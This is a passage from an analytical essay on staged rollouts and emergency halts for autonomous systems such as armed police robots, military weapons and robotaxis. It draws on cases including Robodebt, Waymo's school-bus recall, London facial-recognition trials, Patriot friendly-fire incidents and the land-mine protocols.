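The pilot had already shown a strong sign of trouble, because 58% of the people who were sent a letter about a debt didn't respond, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*. In an email in May 2015, Jason Ryman, a director in the department's compliance branch, suggested that these people were satisfied with what the letter said. He later admitted to the commission that some might never have received it. The letters concerned income from years earlier, and many people had presumably moved. The department counted a lack of response as a debt, whereas an engineer would count an unanswered request as a failure.

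Nobody properly evaluated the pilot before the full release. Scott Britton, a manager who had resisted the launch, said the faults found in the pilot were extensive and far from resolved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, reports that he went on leave in September 2016 and learned while away that the system had gone live. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted it twice because an employer's name didn't match. The department had planned to test the screens on users in 2017.

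Complaints about welfare debts and data matching almost tripled in December 2016. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements but kept the averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that the system complied with the law. In a paper that July, *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), the same office judged many of the scheme's problems avoidable. By then the system was running again, and it had not yet reached most of the people it would affect. The Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews under the version that started in early 2017.

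The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, and later agreed to repay A$746 million. If officials had checked the 1,000 pilot cases against payslips, the fault would have affected at most 1,000 people. The refunds didn't undo all the harm. By early 2017 the press had reported on families who got debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

### When a wrongful act looks like a success

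Robodebt's errors were also hard to see because the department treated each as a separate dispute. In June 2016 a tribunal member upheld one debt, reasoning that averaging was the only way to calculate it. When other members later rejected averaging, the department recalculated the individual debts but kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so few people could see the pattern. In November 2016 a department lawyer recommended waiving a debt of A$2,495 in full. One reason was that defending it would have cost far more. Another, the National Anti-Corruption Commission notes, was that the case might have put the averaging process itself before the tribunal.

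The same problem would be worse with a police robot. A web server records an error when a request fails, but a robot that arrests the wrong man records an arrest, so if the monitoring counts arrests per hour, the faulty version will look like an improvement. If the man complains and the police dispute it, a court may not settle the matter until a year after the rollout ended. If the robot kills him, the main witness is lost and investigators have to rely mainly on the robot's own record.

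London's Metropolitan Police ran into part of this problem when they tested live facial recognition at ten events between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers decided whether to stop anyone the software flagged. A wanted person who walks past undetected leaves no record, so the police measured how often the software missed people by putting photographs of their own staff on a separate list and having them walk past the cameras.

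The police concluded that the system would spot about 70% of wanted people and falsely flag about one passer-by in 1,000. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six of the ten trials, published a much less favourable account in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible and went after the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

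These results are compatible. If 10,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the list, the police figures imply about seven correct alerts and ten false ones. The false alarm rate is low, yet most alerts are wrong. Someone deciding whether to give the system more power needs to know how often its alerts are correct, which the false alarm rate per passer-by doesn't show on its own.

Planted cases would work for armed robots too. A police force could unload the robots' weapons, send volunteers past them with phones, umbrellas and toy pistols, and count the mistakes, since it would know the right answer in each case. As with a hired crowd, the error rate would probably be higher on the street than in the test. Outsiders could also inspect the decision rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended making the rules and algorithms of automated government decisions available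 to independent experts, and one worked example like the one above would have exposed the averaging.

### Waymo's cities and its school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis don't use force, but no other fleet has gone through as many public stages on real streets. Waymo starts in a new city with human supervisors in its cars. In July 2026 it was about to remove them in four cities, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*. At the start of September it began gradually opening the service in three of those cities, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but only to people who had signed up, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That brought the total to 14 cities. Infobae's *Waymo lanza sus robotaxis sin conductor en Denver, San Diego y Tampa* (2026) reports that the company had spent months checking its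 technology on local streets and talking to emergency services and community groups. By then its fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles, according to the same article.

Releasing driverless cars one city at a time is a good way to discover that a city has unusual junctions, but it does not protect against a fault in an update that goes to every city. Waymo sent out such an update in 2025.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, traces some Waymo cars' failure to stay stopped to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. The new release changed how they predicted what others would do, and some cars that had stopped for a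 school bus misclassified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

The release was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, so the fault either didn't occur in the early weeks or went unnoticed. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo decided on a fix on the 30th. It released the fix in steps from 5 November to 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. It later recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, but the remedy was the update it had already installed. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

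The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo's updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

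Waymo also says its cars have 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over the same distance. This can be true despite the school bus fault, because school buses are a tiny part of all driving and a fault there hardly changes the average. A canary deployment judged on average safety would pass. For a police robot, the equivalent rare cases might be encounters with people who are deaf, having a seizure or speaking another language. An evaluation would have to count these groups separately, which takes far more encounters.

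### Who goes first, and did they agree?

Waymo's first riders chose to take part, but the pedestrians and schoolchildren around them didn't. On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). In January 2026 a Waymo car passed one of the district's buses at 7:55 a.m., so the company was evidently still operating during those hours.

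Machines that use force are even less likely to have volunteers. People in London could in theory avoid the cameras by taking another street, but in January 2019 police in Romford stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed and fined him £90 for disorder. For Robodebt, the department consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare, and people were included in the pilot because they had once claimed benefits.

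The data from a canary deployment come from encounters, so they accumulate fastest where police stop the most people. If a poor district has ten times as many encounters as a rich one, a trial there finishes in a tenth of the time. A planner who cares only about efficient testing will therefore send new robots to the poor district first, exposing its residents to faults that have not yet been found. The planner can argue that these residents have the most to gain because they live with the most crime. That may be true, but they should then be asked whether they want the trial.

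Drawing districts by lot would be fairer and give a cleaner comparison. It would be slower, since the draw would sometimes pick a quiet suburb. A force could also insist that the first district include the homes of the people who approved the purchase. Approval from elected local officials is better than nothing, but it isn't the same as consent. For example, Colorado's governor welcomed Waymo's arrival in Denver, but he doesn't speak for every cyclist there. A majority can also easily vote to try out robots on a minority.

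### How armies field weapons

Armies already introduce weapons in steps. The United States starts with *developmental testing*, in which engineers check on a test range whether the weapon meets its specification. In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use it in conditions meant to resemble combat, often with soldiers playing the enemy. Meanwhile the factory builds a small first batch, and by law a major programme can't normally move to full production until the initial operational tests are complete. Some units then receive the weapon before others.

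Operational testing followed by limited fielding looks like a staged rollout, but it provides little evidence. If a missile costs a million dollars, a programme may fire only 30 in its operational tests. By the rule of three, 30 successes out of 30 show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Limited fielding may add no evidence in peacetime, because a weapon can spend a two-year bake time in a warehouse without any encounters.

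Software makes this harder, because an autonomous weapon may change after it has passed its tests. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires new testing after such changes, including those that come from machine learning. The rule is right, but following it is expensive if the software changes every month.

Two recent decisions may weaken this testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He argued that its work was redundant. The Army, Navy and Air Force do run their own operational tests, but they also want the weapons, and the office exists largely to give Congress and the Pentagon's leaders a second opinion. In January 2026 the department's AI strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to fast fielding and set up a board that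 can waive requirements not fixed by statute. The board can't waive the rule about full production, which is in statute, but it could presumably waive the retesting rule for autonomous weapons, which comes from a directive.

Neither decision abolishes the stages. They weaken the checks between them, and a stage without a check only delays the release.

### Shadow mode

Google has a form of shadow mode for web traffic, called *teeing*, which copies each request to the new version, compares the two versions' answers, and discards the new version's. Robots could be tested the same way. The old version would control the robot on patrol while the new one ran on the same machine without controlling it, and the company would record every case in which only the new version would have detained someone.

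This solves much of the numbers problem. The armed canary of 100 units discussed earlier needed about 175,000 injury-free encounters beforehand. A thousand robots already on patrol, each having two encounters an hour, would supply that many in under four days, with nobody at risk from the new version. If the versions disagreed in 1% of cases, people would have to review 1,750 recordings, which a small team could do in a few weeks.

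The department could have shadow-tested Robodebt with very little extra work, because it had thousands of files that staff had already checked by hand, many of them against detailed pay records from employers. It could have run the averaging on those files and compared the results with the correct debts, without sending any letters. The files weren't a random sample, because staff had picked the largest discrepancies, but the comparison would surely have revealed an error built into the method.

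Shadow mode misses a mistake when both versions make it, because they agree and nobody reviews the case. When the versions disagree, the recording shows only what followed the old version's choice. If the new version would have shouted at a man to stop but the old one let him pass, nobody knows whether he would have frozen, argued or run. Much of the danger from a machine that uses force is in what happens after that shout. Google mentions that with teeing, the copy can also influence the live system if they share data. In a police force, this would happen if officers could see what the silent version recommended.

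### Weaker force first, and a person to approve each act

A police force could next let the new version act, but only by using a loudspeaker, or only by following people and calling an officer. Someone it misidentified would then have an unpleasant ten minutes. The Australian government could have introduced Robodebt in a similar way, by spending a year sending letters that only asked about income before it sent any that created a debt.

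People behave differently towards a robot that can't hurt them. Teenagers will throw things at it, and frightened people may not run. Success with a loudspeaker shows that a robot can pick the right person, which is valuable, but not that it can correctly decide when to use force or when to stop. An intermediate stage with stun weapons can still do harm, because they occasionally kill and a robot that carries one may use it in situations where an officer would have talked.

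The other common safeguard is to have a person approve each act during the early stages, but the school bus case shows how this can fail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus with flashing lights and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the worker answered no and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the worker wasn't unusually careless, but the car would have done better without the help. In London, officers also approved the stops of all 14 wrong people.

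Requiring an officer's approval can also make a trial understate the robot's error rate. Suppose a robot wrongly proposes to detain someone once in 100 encounters, and the officer catches nine of every ten such mistakes. The trial will have one wrongful detention per 1,000 encounters. When the police force removes the officer, the rate rises tenfold, even though the software is the same. The force should therefore count the proposals that officers reject as well as the detentions. It should also remove officers in stages, as Waymo does when it takes the supervisors out of its cars.

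### What drug trials do

Medicine has the most experience releasing things that can kill the first people who get them. In March 2006 researchers in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. Within about 90 minutes all six had a violent immune reaction. They later suffered organ failure but survived. If the researchers had waited a day after the first man, only he would have been hurt. European guidance now recommends *sentinel dosing*, in which one person gets the drug and the researchers wait before treating the next.

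The equivalent for robots is a first stage of one unit on one street for one day. Like any tiny first stage, it provides little evidence about rare faults.

Cancer trials often raise the dose by the "3+3" rule. Doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of them reacts. If two or more of the first three react, it doesn't rise. The rule is simple, and anyone can check whether doctors followed it, but it is crude. At a dose that seriously harms half of all patients, it would still allow an increase about one time in six.

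Doctors accept such odds because the patients are very ill, may benefit, have read about the risks and can leave at any time. An ethics committee independent of the drug company must also approve the trial first. People on the street with an armed robot have none of these protections. So the most useful parts of a drug trial to copy would be the wait after the first case, the stopping rule written in advance and the outside committee. The dosing tables matter much less. Consent can't be carried over, and without it the tolerable rate of harm ought to be far lower than in a cancer trial.

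### Is it worth doing?

If an authority is going to field such machines anyway, it has strong reasons to release them in stages. A fault that makes every unit shoot at umbrellas will then reach ten robots instead of 10,000. The delay also does little harm when nothing is urgent. Shadow mode and planted cases put almost nobody at risk from the new version, so a police force would struggle to justify skipping them to save a few weeks.

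In war, people may die because a release is staged. Suppose a new version of a defensive weapon would save two soldiers a day once every unit has it, and staging takes two weeks. The delay could lead to up to 28 deaths. Suppose also that there is a one in 20 chance that the version has a fault that would kill 1,000 people if it were released everywhere at once. Stages that always caught the fault would save about 50 lives on average, so staging would clearly be right. If they caught it only half the time, they would save about 25, and a general could reasonably defend skipping them. But nobody knows the real chance of a fault, and a general under attack is badly placed to estimate it. An army could prepare by putting its likely wartime updates through the stages in peacetime and keeping them ready.

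The other objection is that staging can make a bad system respectable. Each check that Robodebt passed made it harder to argue that the whole idea was wrong. In July 2016, while the faults found in its pilot were still unresolved, officials sent the minister's office a glowing progress summary. By the end of that year the government had twice extended the scheme to cover more years of income. For two years after the Ombudsman reported in April 2017, ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

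A staged rollout compares a new version with an old one, so it can show that the new robots injure fewer people than the old ones, but not that the city should have armed robots at all. Someone has to decide that before the first stage, and the first stage should be small enough, and the contract short enough, that the city can still decide against armed robots afterward.

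## Can a machine that uses force be stopped in time, and what does stopping it cost?

Releasing ten armed robots instead of 10,000 limits how many can go wrong at once, but not what each one can do before somebody stops it.

### How much damage a weapon does before anyone can react

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this amount of harm the weapon's damage potential. It depends partly on the hazard of the task. A robot carrying 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a driverless car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. It also depends on how long a fault lasts before a person corrects it. That time is longer than the halt latency because it includes the period before anyone notices the problem.

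How quickly a weapon's errors can be corrected depends on the person's role. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack. A supervised weapon keeps attacking unless a person intervenes. Nobody can intervene with a fully autonomous weapon, often because it is out of radio contact, so it continues until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

Suppose a police robot can shoot at a new person every two seconds and carries 30 rounds. A fault makes it shoot at people holding umbrellas. Its supervisor takes four seconds to notice and five more to be sure and press the stop button, and the command takes one second to arrive. A supervisor watching ten robots takes 20 seconds to notice. The table also covers a case where a person must approve each shot, wrongly approves one, and then sees the mistake.

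| The person's role | Time until correction | Wrong shots by one robot | Wrong shots by 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | Before the next shot | 1 | 100 |
| Supervises one robot | 10 seconds | 5 | 500 |
| Supervises ten robots | 26 seconds | 13 | 1,300 |
| Absent | None; ammunition lasts 60 seconds | 30 | 3,000 |

If M is the number of rounds, r the number of shots per second and t the time until correction, the number of wrong shots is the smaller of M and r × t. With 30 rounds and ten seconds, supervision only helps if the robot fires fewer than three shots a second, because a faster robot will have emptied its magazine before the stop command arrives. Scharre similarly argues that handing the wheel of a driverless car to an inattentive passenger at motorway speed gives only an illusion of control.

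A faster radio link would help little here, since people account for nine of the ten seconds. Some real weapons fire too fast for a supervisor to limit the damage this way. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, fires up to 75 rounds a second and would use about half its magazine in those ten seconds.

The last column of the table assumes that all 100 robots meet umbrellas at the same time. Scharre argues that armies should plan for something like this, because identical weapons are likely to share any software flaw. He wants armies to add up the potential damage from all the weapons of one type in use at the same time. The top row is probably too pessimistic, since 100 different people would each have to approve the same mistake. Scharre thinks this variety among people naturally protects against mass failure.

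He also compares weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. An Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for any radar. If the sensor mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, because it destroys itself in the attack, but an army that has launched 20 before it learns of the fault may be unable to call them back. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and flew for up to 24 hours could do more damage.

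One objection is that damage potential describes the worst case, and the average may matter more. Suppose human-controlled weapons wrongly kill 1,000 people a year in separate incidents, and autonomous ones have a one in ten chance each year of a single failure that kills 3,000. The autonomous weapons kill 300 a year on average, so an army that cared only about the average would choose them. But nobody can measure the probability of such a failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, mostly among engineers, to one in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two were lost. The average also leaves out the risk that a mass failure during a crisis could start a war.

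### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification system and got no answer, most likely because its power supply had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. US Central Command concluded that they had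 acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Kevin Main and David Williams were killed (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005).

The crew had a minute, six times as long as the umbrella robot's supervisor needed, and a person authorised the launch. But they had little reason to doubt the display. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and according to FlightGlobal they had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft changed course.

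John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked, but that the army never covered this in operator training. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

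Commanders responded with a partial halt, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at whatever the system classes as a threat, so one fired immediately. Hawley believes the missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

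The halt had worked for ten days before one ambiguous word ended it. A safer design would have used separate commands for preparing the launchers and for allowing them to fire. An army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had followed their training.

After that the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. The units launched no more interceptors, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

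Two wrongful shootings in some 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the campaign, so nearly a fifth of those were friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over major actions.

More human control helps, but it won't prevent every such accident. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that an American cruiser shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely. Scharre argues for a human operator because people can stop after one mistake, as they did in 2003. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft.

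### Limits that need no signal

An enemy will try to jam a stop command, so it may never arrive. Scharre describes three ways for a weapon to behave when it loses contact. A *fail-safe* weapon attacks only targets that a person approved beforehand. A *fail-dangerous* one may also use limited force to defend itself. A *fail-deadly* one goes on choosing new targets.

Even the fail-safe weapon can attack people it shouldn't. If a commander approves a building as a target and then learns that families have moved in, the weapon will attack it unless the correction gets through. The police robot with yesterday's list of warrants has the same problem.

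Built-in limits work without any contact with the machine, but someone has to choose them early. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract.

A limit on **ammunition** is the hardest to defeat, because a hacker can't add rounds by radio. If each of the 100 umbrella robots carries three rounds instead of 30, together they can fire at most 300 wrong shots, even with no supervisor.

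**A cap on engagements** locks the weapon after, say, two attacks until a person unlocks it. This cuts the worst case for the 100 robots from 3,000 shots to 200 without reducing the ammunition they carry. But a cap in software can fail with the rest of the software, and a robot facing five real attackers would lock before it had engaged them all.

**Time limits** switch the weapon off after a set period. A battery that runs flat does this more reliably than a software timer. A weapon could also require fresh permission every ten minutes and lock itself if none came. Jamming would then stop it within ten minutes, which is safe for bystanders but gives the enemy an easy way to disarm it.

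**Area limits** keep the weapon inside a boundary. They depend on its knowing where it is, and enemies can fake satellite navigation signals.

Self-destruction deals with weapons left behind after a fight. It has to be reliable and happen where the explosion won't hurt anyone.

An authority can also combine these limits with staging. If the first stage is ten robots with three rounds each, the authority knows before it starts that they can fire at most 30 shots before somebody reloads them. This bound requires no canary statistics and holds even for faults nobody anticipated, but up to 30 people could still be shot.

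### What the law requires of mines

The idea of a weapon that switches itself off is more than a century old. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The most exact rules cover land mines and appear in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since no person chooses its victim. The protocol's limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, among others. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. With both features, no more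 than one mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and no more than ten may still work after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail up to once in 100 times, since 1% of 10% is one in 1,000. Two mediocre mechanisms can thus meet a demanding standard. But they may not be independent, because a bad batch of batteries or a very cold winter could disable both in the same mines. Staged rollouts exist to address this weakness of redundancy.

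Failure rates measured in tests can also be much too low. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002 the audit office of the US Congress noted that the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of 0.01% would have left about 12 of them unexploded. A contractor clearing just one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand unexploded mines of this kind.

Self-destruction also does not protect a child who steps on the mine on the third day, while it is still active. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

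### Limits proposed for autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed rules for autonomous weapons in 2021. The rules would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. They would limit how long other autonomous weapons operate, over how large an area and on what scale, so that a person can judge each attack. They would also restrict these weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and require human supervisors who can switch them off in time.

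The Red Cross proposal contains no numbers like those in the mine protocol. That is understandable, since ten minutes may be short for a weapon in the open sea and far too long in a town. But a limit with no number is hard to check, and an army could call a 24-hour patrol "limited". A treaty could require each army to write down its own figures for each weapon before using it, which would at least give inspectors something to compare with the records.

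Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the same convention that contains the mine protocol. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of such weapons. Since then the group has had to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so any one government can block the result. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for the group to finish that work with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against. At the start of October 2026 governments had still not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the group's mandate was due to end with the convention's review conference in November.

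### What a halt costs

Halting a defence is also risky, as Patriot's record shows. According to the Defense Science Board, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending in 2003. Patriot intercepted eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. If the Air Force had withdrawn the authority to fire straight after the Tornado was shot down, White would probably have lived. But Iraq fired the nine missiles over about 30 days, which is an average of three in the ten days between the two shootings, and at the time the coalition feared chemical warheads.

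One missile that gets through can kill far more people than a mistaken shooting. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown until it looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the battery would have cleared the error in about a minute and could have saved the soldiers, but a commander who expects missiles at any moment will be reluctant to switch off the defence.

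A more limited halt was possible in 2003. Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and American units fired at no real anti-radiation missiles in the whole campaign. Turning off only the anti-radiation missile function after 23 March would therefore not have stopped any unit from firing at a real one, though no one could have been sure of that then. It also wouldn't have saved White, because the false track that led to his death was of a ballistic missile. Still, switching off one function is often the better choice when investigators know which one failed.

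Weapons also differ from stock exchanges, which halt trading for everybody at once. Scharre notes that war has no outside referee to call a time-out. An army that halts its weapons usually does so alone, and the enemy may be waiting to exploit the halt.

A stopped vehicle harms people in other ways. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, waiting Waymo cars blocked streets when traffic was already slow because the signals were out. The company suspended its service that evening and brought the cars back gradually, partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Stopping was the right default for a single car that could not determine how to proceed, but it became a hazard when many cars stopped at once.

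Other fleets have stopped without anyone giving an order. Wired reported that in June 2022 nearly 60 of Cruise's driverless cars stopped around San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. On 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis reportedly froze in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside, and police attributed it to a system failure. Having a car stop when it loses contact seems cautious, but if the whole fleet depends on one server, a single fault at the company can stop cars throughout the fleet.

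Suppose each of 10,000 delivery robots crosses two roads an hour and each crossing takes 30 seconds. Each robot then spends one minute in 60 on the road, so stopping them all instantly at a random moment would leave about 167 in front of traffic. If the command let each robot finish its crossing first, there would be almost none, but this would not help if the fault were in how the robots cross roads.

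### What is a safe way to stop?

A stopped machine needs a state in which it does little harm. Engineers of driverless cars call this a minimal risk condition, and for a car it usually means standing at the side of the road. Switching off a drone in flight does not achieve this, because the drone falls and may hit someone.

The safe state can also change from one second to the next. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet because she was trapped underneath. Staying still would have been far better. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the United States.

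Factories use more than one kind of emergency stop. Some cut the power at once, while others keep it on until the machine has come to a controlled stop. A robot holding a man's arm needs a similar choice. If it freezes, he may be stuck in its grip with nobody near, and if it lets go on a staircase, he may fall. The best default is probably to loosen the grip slowly, lock any weapon, keep the cameras running and call an officer.

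Aborting a strike with a weapon already in flight requires somewhere harmless for it to land. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia were steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. This worked because somebody was watching, the link to the bomb held, and there was an empty field within reach. For an autonomous weapon, such a place should be chosen before launch.

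An armed robot that has stopped is still dangerous. It carries ammunition that somebody could steal, and people nearby can't tell whether it has really stopped. Scharre adds that a weapon ignoring commands can close off an area even if it never fires, because nobody dares go near. He compares this to accidentally laying a minefield.

### The stop command as a target

Anyone who can send a valid stop command can disarm the force. Brian Hall, who worked on autonomy for the US military's Joint Staff, warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that a cyberattack might disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it. If the weapon locks itself whenever it loses contact, an attacker can disable it by jamming its signal, without breaking into the system.

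People at home, as well as enemies abroad, might want the stop command. Somebody planning a coup could stop the robots guarding parliament an hour before moving in. A usurper who already controls the robots would want to make sure that nobody else's stop command works. So the system has to resist both forged stops and attempts to block genuine ones. Protection against forgery tends to make blocking easier, because each extra password or signature that makes a false stop less likely also gives an insider one more thing to withhold.

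Scharre argues against removing a machine's radio link, which some armies might prefer to do. He accepts that this may somewhat reduce the chance of a hack. But malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and then nobody can regain control, so he expects the consequences of a hack to be much worse without a link.

Designers can limit the harm a stolen command can do. If a stop channel can only make a weapon hold fire, and can never choose a target or load software, a thief could use it to disarm the weapon but not to attack. Each command should carry a digital signature and a number that works only once, or an attacker could record a genuine stop command and replay it later. Separate keys for each district would prevent one theft from disarming the whole country. Designers can also make stopping easier than restarting, for example by letting one person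 stop a robot but requiring two to restart it.

The oldest protection is a switch that people can reach. Scharre observes that armies use today's supervised weapons on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard, who can physically disable a weapon if its software fails. The controls are wired, so jamming doesn't affect them. A patrol robot has no crew, and any suspect could press a stop button on its chest. A police force might accept that risk for a robot that only detains people, since the suspect would escape without anyone being shot, but an army wouldn't accept it for a weapon at the front.

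### One unit, one area or all of them

The wider the halt, the more faults it covers and the more it costs.

| What stops | Faults it suits | Main cost | What a forged command achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | A broken camera or a damaged gripper | One gap, or one obstacle in the road | Disarms one robot |
| One area | Jamming, a wrong map, a bad order from a local commander | A district without protection | Opens one district to attack |
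| Every robot with one version | A faulty update | Small early in a rollout, large at the end | Depends on how far the version has spread |
| The whole fleet | A fault nobody can locate, or a hijacked network | Every gap and obstacle at once | Disarms the whole force |

If an operator doesn't know what caused a mistake, it is usually better to stop too many units than too few, then release those that turn out to be unaffected. If a robot shoots at an umbrella because its camera is cracked, it is reasonable to stop only that robot, but if an update caused the mistake, robots in other cities may repeat it. Stopping too many units is more dangerous when other people depend on them for protection. An air force that shut down its whole missile defence after every mistake would invite an attack, and an enemy could even try to provoke mistakes to trigger a shutdown.

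Staging makes this choice easier, because it keeps two versions in service. If a third of the air defence batteries have the new software and the army has mixed them among the others, it can halt that third and still cover most of the front. If all the batteries have it, the commander must choose between a defence that may shoot down friendly aircraft and no defence. An army could therefore keep some batteries on the old version for longer than it needs to for statistical reasons, so that it can halt the rest and still have some air defence.

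The operator should also restart the robots in stages, switching on a few first and watching what they do. Switching 10,000 back on together would repeat the original risk if the repair was wrong, and all of them might send requests for instructions at once, as the taxis did in San Francisco. The restart order must also have only one meaning, so that an order to make the launchers ready does not fire them.

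## Who can halt a dangerous deployment today?

A stop command is useful only if someone is authorised to send it and the people who receive it obey. *Halt authority* is the recognised power to order a halt and have others carry it out. Regulators, safety officers, medical boards, military commanders and software companies all hold some version of it. They differ in how fast they can act, how much they know, and how much they lose by stopping.

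### Regulators: the Boeing 737 MAX

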